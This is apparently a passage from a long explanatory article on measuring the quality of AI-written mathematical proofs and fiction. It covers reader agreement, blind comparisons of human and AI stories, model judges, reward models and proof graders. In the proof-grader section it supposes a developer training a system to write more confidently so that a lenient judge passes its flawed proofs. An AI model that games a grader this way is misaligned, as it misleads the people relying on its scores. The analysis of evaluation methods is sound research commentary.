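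Scoring exposition as well as correctness would help, and First Proof's referees have assessed both, but a high score for smooth writing could be misleading. Tao and those referees find that AI-written proofs often cover the most important parts too quickly. Tao also warns that writing can be too polished. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. A proof without such signs may be hard to learn from, even if it is easy to read.

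As a practical test, Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. An audience of experts could apply this test, though it would take their time and they might disagree. The outcome also depends on the speaker, so the same proof could pass with one author and fail with another.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, objects that Tao's stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. Alan Turing's 1936 paper went through all of them, but its decisive step came earlier, when Turing saw that he could treat a clerk following fixed rules as a mathematical object. Counting proofs, even well-explained ones, does not directly credit that step.

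### Is solving problems the means or the end?

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that more than 7,200 people had signed by September 16. The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then studied and simplified. They say solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so AI companies that treat it as a benchmark may harm mathematics even when their proofs are correct.

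The medallists say the process should ideally end with a textbook presentation that a graduate or even undergraduate student can study, but they do not propose a way to measure understanding. One could measure it by checking whether students can learn the result and use its methods, though for a major theorem, the textbook might take decades to appear.

Gowers agrees that people learn from working on problems, whether or not they solve them. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. Finding this pattern later helped him understand polynomials.

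He declined to sign because he doesn't think that all mathematicians share the same primary goal. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and see understanding as an important means. Gowers does not want to call either attitude wrong. (He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but says the company has never paid him.)

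A list of important problems and a proof checker would give mathematicians who mainly want solutions a fairly clear criterion, once they agreed on the list. Other mathematicians would also need some test of understanding. A benchmark could report both results separately, but combining them into one score would require deciding how much each is worth, and the two groups disagree about that.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding and proof change. He writes that mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and proofs too long for any one person to absorb fully. They also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so he thinks they can build on verified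 machine proofs in the same way.

On this view, any fixed test of understanding would eventually go out of date. One could still measure whether people find a theorem useful, but that would miss some of the value of its proof. Someone who only cites the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n can add the numbers up to 100, but doesn't learn the proof's method of pairing terms. In the same publication, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, argues that mathematicians should first examine their own incentives, because universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

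### Attempts to measure a proof's value

One approach is to learn from the choices people have made. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied accepted answers on Mathematics Stack Exchange, where the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. Programs checked features such as correct formulas, and language models judged written criteria such as whether an argument was brief and clear. The programs' score would rank an accepted answer above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the written criteria would do so 65 to 66% of the time.

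This doesn't show that correctness is unimportant to readers, because programs are poor at checking mathematics written in ordinary prose. Spangher and colleagues also trained a model directly on the texts and people's choices. Across their mathematics tasks, the written criteria did not account for 8 to 26% of the preference that this model could predict. The model's score is measurable, but the model predicts what people chose, and someone may accept an answer because it was the first to help.

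Lehalle suggests describing a proof's structure formally instead. Authors would divide the proof into lemmas and record which assumptions each lemma uses and in which other settings it works. Readers could then see which parts they might reuse and which assumptions keep the result from being stronger. Much of this description can be checked, but it doesn't rank proofs, and Lehalle doesn't claim it predicts which proofs mathematicians will prefer. Counting reusable lemmas would favour trivial ones, since they tend to work in almost any setting.

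Another candidate is fruitfulness, or how much good mathematics a result leads to. Tao proposed this idea in 2007, and Gangloff discusses scoring new concepts by the theorems that follow from them. Such a score can take a long time to become informative. In the late 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted the physical concept of entropy to abstract dynamical systems. Donald Ornstein used it to settle a major classification problem in 1970, and Lewis Bowen extended it to a much wider class of systems in 2010. A count made in 1960 would have missed both results. A count made today could also mislead, because an AI system can easily prove thousands of consequences of almost any concept, and someone would still have to decide which of them matter.

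## Why is there no agreed score for a story?

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued in *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) that chess is a poor test of a mind, because a mindless program could in principle play it perfectly by checking every possible continuation. He proposed a storytelling contest instead.

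In Bringsjord's test, a computer and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence. In his example, a man called Gregor wakes up with a shell-like abdomen and a tentacle in place of his right arm. Each contestant writes the most interesting and literary story it can from that sentence, and a human judge reads both. The machine wins if the judge can't tell which story it wrote. Bringsjord limited the stories to fewer than 500 words to give machines a reasonable chance.

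Bringsjord still predicted that machines would never write the better story. Good storytelling, he wrote, "will always be the sole province of human masters", because authors have to see the world through their characters' eyes, which he thought takes consciousness. By then he had spent seven years and about $750,000 on story-writing software. His program Brutus.1 wrote short tales of betrayal from a formal definition of betrayal, but it couldn't have entered the contest because it had no knowledge of insects. In a later essay, *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, he also dismissed the hope that neural networks would learn to create convincing characters by themselves, though today's language models are neural networks that learned to write from text.

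The contest's rule is about whether a judge can identify the author, while the prediction is about who writes better. A machine could write the better story and still lose because a judge recognized a verbal habit, just as "we are done" helped readers spot the Ganesalingam–Gowers program. It could also win with a dull story if people wrote equally dull ones.

Machines have since done well by the contest's rule, at least against amateurs. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), five students guessed whether a person or a machine had written each of 97 stories of about 450 words. They were right 56% of the time overall, but only 27% for stories by OpenAI's GPT-4, which they mostly took for human work. The human stories came from a Reddit forum for aspiring writers.

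Master writers are harder for AI to beat. In a 2024 test, six literary experts rated film synopses of about 600 words, 60 by the novelist Patricio Pron and 120 by GPT-4. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reports that the experts favoured GPT-4's texts only 13% of the time. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and in 2025 a specially trained model beat writers from top American writing programmes in blind comparisons of short passages. None of these tests reproduced Bringsjord's contest exactly. His "never" already looks wrong for good young writers and short texts, and a contest between a master and a 2026 model would be a much fairer test of the rest of his claim.

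### Five ways to judge a story

The simplest method is a rating scale. Harel-Canada and colleagues developed the Psychological Depth Scale, on which readers score a story from 1 to 5 for authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and the emotion it provokes. They derived these qualities by grouping 143 criteria from 95 books and articles. The scale measures how readers say a story affected them, so a manipulative story could score well for emotion. Readers also use the numbers differently, so two people who respond to a story in the same way may give it different scores.

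A pairwise comparison avoids that problem, because the reader only has to choose the better of two stories. The Bradley–Terry model can then turn many choices into ratings. But a choice doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether either story was good.

Having readers guess the author, as in Bringsjord's contest, measures how closely a story matches what they expect of a machine, and those expectations can be wrong. In the Psychological Depth study, GPT-4's stories had more grammatical errors than the other models' stories, and the students took them as a sign of a human author.

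Readers' beliefs about the author could also affect their ratings, so most researchers hide who wrote each story. The effect may be small. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 readers rated short stories, which averaged 4.72 when labelled as human work, 4.52 when labelled as AI work and 4.37 without a label. The differences were not statistically significant, but each group had so few readers that the experiment could have missed an effect even if the AI label lowered ratings by half a point.

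Expert checklists break the verdict into smaller questions. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, adapted from a psychological test of creativity, has 14 yes-or-no questions about a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Marco and colleagues recount that experts applied it to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by models from 2023, and the human stories met far more of the criteria. A checklist shows where two experts disagree. But adding up the yes answers gives every question the same weight, and the writer of a fine story may have chosen not to meet several of the criteria.

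The psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique in 1982. Experts in a field judge the works independently, using their own sense of what is creative. If they largely agree, researchers use their shared judgement as the measure of creativity. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe the technique as the widely accepted gold standard for subjective judgements of creative work. It measures what a particular group of experts values at a particular time, so the choice of experts partly determines the criterion.

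### Careless judging and differences of taste

Suppose readers score stories from 1 to 10. Each score is the opinion the reader would settle on after several careful readings, plus an error that changes from one reading to the next. The error might arise because the reader is tired, skips a page or has just finished something better. Averaging the scores of enough readers nearly removes these errors. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they typically shift the average of 25 readers by about 0.3 points and the average of 225 readers by about 0.1.

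Adding more readers doesn't remove differences of taste. Suppose every reader scores without error, and story A ends with the narrator explaining what it all meant. Half the readers like this and give the story 8, while the other half find it patronising and give it 4. Everyone gives story B a 6. Both stories average 6, whether the panel has 20 readers or 20,000. But A would average 6.8 and win if 70% of the panel liked explanations, and would average 5.2 and lose if only 30% did. A larger panel makes the average more precise, but the choice of whom to recruit determines which story wins.

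*StoryScope* (2026) reports that narrators explicitly explain the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. AI plots also have fewer loose ends and fewer jumps in time. These differences can be measured, but whether they are faults depends on the reader.

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected written reasons from trained writers and college-educated general readers who had judged the same passages. The general readers often rewarded writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images worked, and they marked down passages that explained too much. In one case, a trained writer praised a passage for its idiosyncratic, internet-flavoured voice, while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the plainer alternative. Another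 general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace was known for long sentences. Both groups read carefully and noticed the same features, but they valued them differently.

An intra-observer study, in which the same people score the same stories twice, can show how much of the disagreement between readers is error. Suppose the squared difference between two readers' scores for the same story averages 4, and the squared difference between one reader's first and second scores averages 1.5. Errors contribute equally to both figures, so the remaining 2.5 comes from lasting differences of opinion. However, people who remember their first score tend to repeat it, which makes their errors look too small.

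A single reader's standard can also be unsettled. After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the trained writers which of their preferred passages were AI-generated. One writer realised that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more unusual. That writer's choice may have been repeatable, but it followed a criterion they did not endorse on reflection.

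### How well do readers agree?

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured agreement on the Psychological Depth Scale with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges and can treat a gap between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Their alpha was 0.72, so the students disagreed 28% as much as they would have by chance. Alpha for each of the five qualities was between 0.70 and 0.74. That is high for something as personal as a reaction to a story, but the study's design helped. The researchers chose the five most promising of 47 applicants, all students of English or psychology, and trained them together beforehand. The stories also varied widely in quality, because they came from sources as different as GPT-4 and a small, weak model. Readers agree more easily when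 they compare a good story with a bad one than when they compare two good ones, so the same students would probably have had a lower alpha on a set of published stories.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of two groups of readers. One was 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual graduate degree for American creative writers, and the other was 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Both groups read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI model, and chose the better written. In some pairs, the model had only been given instructions and examples (prompting), and in others it had also been trained further on an author's books (fine-tuning).

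| Readers | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected and trained students | Rate 97 stories on five qualities | Alpha 0.72 |
| MFA-trained writers | Human passage or prompted AI | Kappa 0.41 |
| MFA-trained writers | Human passage or fine-tuned AI | Kappa 0.67 |
| General readers | Human passage or prompted AI | Kappa 0.08 |
| General readers | Human passage or fine-tuned AI | Kappa 0.12 |

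If chance agreement is about 50%, a kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage about 54% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes. They also note that the general readers as a group clearly preferred the AI passages, which purely random choices would not produce. However, a modest shared preference could coexist with either varied tastes or a lot of hasty reading. Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two, but asking the same readers to choose again would.

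The higher kappa figures for the MFA-trained writers also have two possible explanations. Training may make people better at noticing what is in a text, or it may teach them to like the same things, since these writers attended similar programmes in one country. Either would raise kappa, but only better noticing would give other readers a reason to defer to these writers.

Marco and colleagues looked for patterns in readers' preferences across five earlier studies, which covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the mood varied, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's preferences from them. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most in each reader's model. One group consisted mainly of general readers, whose preferences depended more on readability and sentence structure.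 The other consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, whose preferences depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes of mood.

On this account, studies of AI fiction reach different conclusions because they ask different readers. Business students favoured the AI texts 57.6% of the time, literature students 23%, and the experts who used the Torrance checklist 2.2%. However, the studies also used different texts. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared stories by general-purpose chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. The gap between 57.6% and 2.2% therefore reflects differences in the writers as well as the readers.

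The MFA experiment is better evidence that the verdict depends on the reader, because experts and general readers judged the same pairs of passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's article appears to use the same expert judgements with a smaller group of 131 general readers. Going by the majority verdict on each pair, experts preferred the human passage to the prompted AI passage in 82.7% of pairs, and general readers did so in 44%.

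*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends separate measures for individual attributes, based on theories of narrative, instead of a single benchmark for narrative quality. This should help where an attribute has a fairly clear definition, such as whether a narrator is reliable. But anyone who wants to know which story is better still has to decide how much each attribute counts.

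### Two results that seem to conflict

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to choose the more creative of two plots, one by a person and one by a model. The annotators chose the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (August 2026) reported that readers found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality. Both tests were blind, but they differed in most other ways.

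| | Lu and colleagues | Tutone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Summaries of film plots | Short stories |
| Human writing | Plots of existing films | 100 randomly chosen Reddit stories |
| AI writing | Models available by mid-2024 | Five models from late 2025 |
| Readers | 18 trained annotators, at least two per pair | 115 volunteers, about 2.2 ratings per story |
| Question | Which plot is more creative? | How good is this story, from 1 to 5, on 11 qualities? |
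| Result | Human plot preferred in 88% of pairs | No significant difference on 9 of 11 qualities |

Tutone and colleagues' measure was noisy because each story got only about two ratings, so one harsh reader could give a good story a low score. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, so nobody compared two versions of the same idea. Native Italian speakers made up 91% of the readers, who could read the stories in English or Italian. Google's Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them sound more like machine writing.

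These weaknesses make it hard to detect a small difference, but they can't account for the whole conflict. Random errors spread scores out without favouring either side, and the average score for creativity was 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. Allowing for sampling error, the human stories might have had a true lead of about 0.14 points at most. If these readers had shared the annotators' strong preference, the human average should have been clearly higher. (The AI stories did score significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, but with eleven comparisons, two such results are weak evidence of a real lead.)

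Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two results, but probably not all of it. The AI plots in the earlier test came from *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, whereas Tutone and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the Psychological Depth study, GPT-4's stories scored significantly higher than popular Reddit stories for empathy and narrative complexity, and about the same on the other three qualities. So GPT-4 could match Reddit's amateurs around the time it and similar models were losing badly to film plots.

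That suggests the kind of text and the human writing it was compared with made a large difference. Many people have usually revised a film plot before it is filmed, while a random Reddit story may be somebody's first attempt. A summary also removes the prose, which language models write fluently, and leaves the plot, which *StoryScope* finds tidy and linear in their stories. Lu and colleagues' question also focused annotators on plot, telling them to consider how predictable it was and how original its events were. A reader could find a story well written and moving and still call its plot predictable.

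Both results can therefore be right about what they measured. They don't show how much each difference between the studies contributed, because the stories, readers and questions all changed at once. To find out, researchers would have to have both kinds of readers answer both kinds of questions about the same stories.

### Blind comparisons with trained writers

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is the most thorough recent comparison of AI with skilled writers. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, three MFA-trained writers wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three AI models from 2024 received the same instructions.

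The same 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work. They strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, excluding the passages the writers had been asked to recreate. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs. General readers, who had already leaned towards the prompted AI passages, preferred the fine-tuned ones by a wider margin than the experts did.

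The 62% is the share of pairs in which at least two of the three experts chose the AI passage. Individual experts chose it about 58% of the time. A majority vote tends to widen a small lead, which can make a mild preference look stronger.

Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing features that made the passages recognizable as AI writing. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages with higher AI-detection scores, and clichés explained some of that effect.

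The result is striking, but the task favored the fine-tuned model, which had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had twenty excerpts. Everyone worked from a summary of an existing passage, so nobody had to invent a plot, whereas Bringsjord's contestants would have had to invent their own stories. The writers were also imitating someone else, which most of them would not choose as a way to show their talent.

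In a smaller test from July 2026, reported in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, a professional screenwriter compared complete short-drama scripts by an AI system with the human originals and preferred the AI version in 9 of 15 pairs. Coin tosses would favor the AI version at least nine times in about 30% of such tests, so the result is barely evidence of a preference. It does suggest that the AI scripts were not obviously worse.

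Readers may still prefer human writing in longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), fifteen avid readers read 8,000-word excerpts from novels in two English versions, one by a professional translator and one by an AI system. They preferred the human translations, although they couldn't reliably tell which version was which. A translator doesn't invent the plot or the characters, so the study tested prose over about 30 pages. Weaknesses that readers forgive in a 450-word passage may become tiresome at that length.

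Judging stories one or two at a time also hides how similar they are. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used an automated method to decide which of two stories was closer to a third. Depending on the model, only 9% to 17% of AI stories were closer to a human story than to another AI story. A reader might give each of twenty AI stories 8 out of 10 on its own, yet be bored by the fifth. This similarity matters to a magazine editor who has to fill a year of issues, but scores for single stories don't include it.

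### What it costs to detect a small difference

A chess developer whose patch is worth 10 Elo points expects the new version to score 51.4% against the old one. Suppose a developer of story-writing software makes an equally small improvement, so that readers prefer the new version's story in 51.4% of pairs. The calculation is the same as for the chess patch, except that without draws a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 0.316:

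1.96 × 0.5 / √N < 0.0144

This takes about 4,600 comparisons, compared with about 1,850 games for the chess patch.

The larger difference is the time each result takes. One processor core can play 1,850 fast games in about 15 hours, and Stockfish's developers use such games to test many changes every week. The students in the Psychological Depth study took about five minutes to read and rate a 450-word story. Comparing two such stories would therefore take about ten minutes, and 4,600 comparisons would take about 770 hours. At $75 for ten pairs, the rate Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid, the readers would cost almost $35,000. The developer would need about 9,500 comparisons, or nearly 1,600 hours, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

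Longer texts take much more time to compare. At 250 words a minute, reading two novels of 100,000 words each takes more than 13 hours, so 4,600 comparisons would take about 62,000 hours. Large differences take fewer comparisons to detect. A preference of 58%, like the individual experts' preference for the fine-tuned passages, shows up after about 150 comparisons, or 25 hours with short texts.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison is independent and that the readers' tastes stay the same from one test to the next. If one person made all 4,600 comparisons, the result would describe that person's taste. With a mixed panel, the result depends on the proportion of experts. Individual experts chose the fine-tuned AI passages 58% of the time, and general readers chose them 70% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of judgements from each group would choose them 64% of the time,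 and one with 38% expert judgements 65.4% of the time. Recruiting different readers would therefore produce a gain of 1.4 points, as large as the improvement that the developer spent 770 hours looking for.

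## Can a language model replace the human judge?

A language model can choose between two 450-word stories in seconds, so it could get through the 4,600 comparisons that would take human readers 770 hours. Experts spent about 45 minutes on each QEDBench proof, while a cheap model can grade an olympiad proof for less than a fifth of a cent. Researchers call a language model used this way an "LLM judge", or model judge. Saving this time and money is useful only if the model's verdicts predict people's verdicts well enough.

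### How to build a model judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. A prompt for comparing two stories contains the writing task, the stories labelled A and B, some criteria, and an instruction to give reasons and then name the better one. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) wrote several such prompts for *LitBench*, tried them on 500 practice pairs, and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. One prompt listed imagery, tension and insight among its criteria. Another asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is a different question because it is openly about the taste of a particular group.

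A language model that grades proofs can also receive a reference solution, so it doesn't have to solve the problem first. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof to grade, a correct solution and marking guidelines.

A reward model learns from people's choices instead of following written criteria. It reads one text at a time and returns a number r. For each pair of stories in the training data, the training procedure reduces

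L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the story that people chose scores one point higher than the other, σ is 0.73 and L is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, L is 1.31. Training lowers L, which pushes the two scores towards the order people chose. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each story's strength equal to eʳ. A generative reward model also learns from people's choices, but it outputs its judgment as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning.

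*POLARIS* (2026), which describes a method for teaching small models to write long stories, uses a prompted judge with a detailed rubric instead of a trained reward model. It argues that a reward model reduces quality to one number, needs its own training, and can go out of date as the texts it judges change.

### Do story judges agree with people?

LitBench tests judges on pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, and counts the story with more upvotes as the better one. Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, and Fein and colleagues corrected for two of their faults. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the winning story was the newer one. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Both corrections mattered, since a small reward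 model trained on data without the first levelled off at 65% accuracy, and one trained without the second levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

On the 2,480 test pairs, the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Much smaller reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%. Training a generative reward model to reason before its verdict reduced its accuracy to 72%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that trained reward models followed people's ratings of story feedback more closely than a panel of prompted models did.

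Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, made the test harder by removing easy clues: they discarded texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Fourteen language models prompted to act as judges agreed with the annotators just 53.9% of the time on average.

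The paper also reports 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but that is one model's result in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of its type scored between 50% and 63%. Prompted judges also varied widely around their average. Doubao 1.5 Pro was right on 68.7% of the 1,200 English pairs, far better than chance. OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be guessing. It seems to have favoured qualities that the annotators disliked.

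*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, a test of language models as judges of texts that average more than 9,000 tokens (words or word fragments). It covers research reports, scientific surveys and other documents, and its creative-writing part reuses 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The best of 32 combinations of model and instructions was right 67% of the time across all tasks.

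| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | LongJudgeBench, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Reddit users | 20 AI models | 20 AI models |
| Source of the verdict | Reddit votes | At least 2 of 3 annotators | At least 2 of 3 annotators |
| Average untrained judge | 67% | 54% | 58% |
| Best untrained judge | 73% | 69% (English only) | 64% |
| Best trained judge | 78% | 82% (English only) | Not tested |

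Chen and colleagues also measured how much extra guidance helps. When judges had to decide whether a final answer was correct, a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. A rubric raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports. On creative writing, a rubric left the average unchanged at 58%. Creative writing had no suitable reference answer, since a good story doesn't have to resemble another good story. A rubric can list qualities such as originality and style, but readers weigh them differently.

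Newer models were not reliably better judges. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 scored 53% on the creative-writing pairs, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 62% to 64%.

### A preference for machine writing

Readers in Tutone and colleagues' August 2026 study saw little difference between human and AI stories, but the model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, originality and value, so those scores couldn't have helped anyone choose between them. Its scores for human stories varied, but its ratings for surprise were almost unrelated to readers' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01).

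Noise in the readers' ratings may have lowered that correlation, but it doesn't explain why the judge favoured AI stories so consistently. The study used only one judge, a model from 2024, so it can't show how current models would behave.

Newer evidence comes from academic writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write sections of papers, then asked model judges to compare them with the sections that human experts had written. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. The paper assumes that the expert's section is better, which is reasonable for a set of good papers but won't hold for every pair. It then adjusted the judges' rubrics on a training set of expert writing, and judges using the new rubrics favoured the human sections of papers outside that set. The new rubrics may describe good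 academic writing, or they may only describe features that distinguish human writing from a model's.

### How much agreement is possible?

A judge that matches readers 65% of the time could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often readers agree with one another. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 70% of readers prefer one and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen readers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judge that always picks the more popular story matches a random reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. So a judge can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other and still disagree with 30% of them on each pair.

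If chance agreement between readers is 50%, there is a simple upper limit on how often any judge can match a single reader:

maximum accuracy = (1 + √κ) / 2

where κ is Cohen's kappa between readers. For the general readers in the MFA experiment, whose kappa was 0.08 on prompted AI passages, the limit is about 64%. For the trained writers, at 0.41, it is 82%. The limit is higher when a judge has to match a majority verdict, because a majority is more predictable than one reader.

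In a follow-up test by Fein and colleagues, two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowd-workers compared these, they chose the reward model's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%. That is a weak result for a comparison of extremes, but it is hard to interpret, because if the workers agreed as little as the general readers in the MFA experiment, even a perfect judge could not have scored above about 64%.

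Human disagreement does much less to explain the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench. At least two of three annotators agreed with each verdict, so the annotators matched the verdicts at least 67% of the time on average. Prompted judges averaged only 54%. An outside reader would probably do somewhat worse than the annotators, since each annotator's own vote helped decide the verdict.

Another approach is to count the model judge as an extra member of the human panel. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) had three experts rate 80 stories, then added each candidate judge as a fourth annotator and calculated the agreement among all four. This puts people and the model on the same scale, but it can make a bad judge look better than it is. Three of the six pairs of annotators contain only humans, so agreement between the experts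 can keep the total high even when the model disagrees with them.

### Proof graders

Models are very good at checking final answers. Luong and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders on 98.9% of short answers to olympiad problems. The main difficulty in this task is recognising the same answer written in a different form.

Proofs are harder to grade, even though a model's average scores can closely track those of human experts. Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's average scores for 14 AI systems with the experts' averages. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. They also asked several models to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the human grader only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for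 guessing.

Unlike ProofAutoGrader, the models that sorted single proofs had no reference solution or marking guidelines. But much of the gap between the two tests comes from averaging.

### Right about systems, wrong about proofs

Suppose a judge passes 80% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If a fraction v of a system's proofs are valid, the judge will pass a fraction

0.8v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.5v

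of them on average. System A writes valid proofs 70% of the time and system B 50%, so the judge passes 65% of A's proofs and 55% of B's. It ranks them correctly. With many systems and enough proofs from each, the judge's pass rates would lie close to a straight line when plotted against the true rates, and the correlation would be close to 1.

Yet the judge is wrong about nearly a quarter of the individual proofs. Of every 100 proofs by B, it rejects 10 valid ones and passes 55, of which 15 are flawed. A developer can still use the judge to find out which system is better, but a mathematician can't rely on it to tell whether a particular proof is right.

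The ranking also depends on the judge making the same kinds of error for every system. Suppose B's developers train it to write more confidently, and the judge now passes 60% of its flawed proofs. B's pass rate rises to 70%, above A's, although its proofs are no better. Judging more proofs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven judges on the university-level proofs of QEDBench. Human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, at 72.2%, but partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones, which is about 128 wrong passes and 83 wrong rejections per 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was slightly further from the experts', at 74.1%, but it made fewer errors, with about 123 wrong passes and 59 wrong rejections. Gonzalez and colleagues consider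 it the strongest judge, yet it still passed 38% of the flawed proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of them.

The errors also varied by subject, which could easily distort a comparison between systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average, while DeepSeek-V3's scores in complex analysis were 0.14 too low. The human graders in complex analysis did not require routine steps to be written out in full, but the models did. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found similar harshness in newer models such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They added a more lenient marking policy after the models took off too many points and overlooked valid partial reasoning in students' answers.

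### Cheap judges and panels

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, asked whether a judge with a reference solution still needs to be an expensive model. He used the same 1,000 olympiad proofs as Luong and colleagues, but the judges decided only whether each proof should pass, meaning a score of at least 6 out of 7. The table gives results for a sample of 200 proofs. The GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Gemma models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

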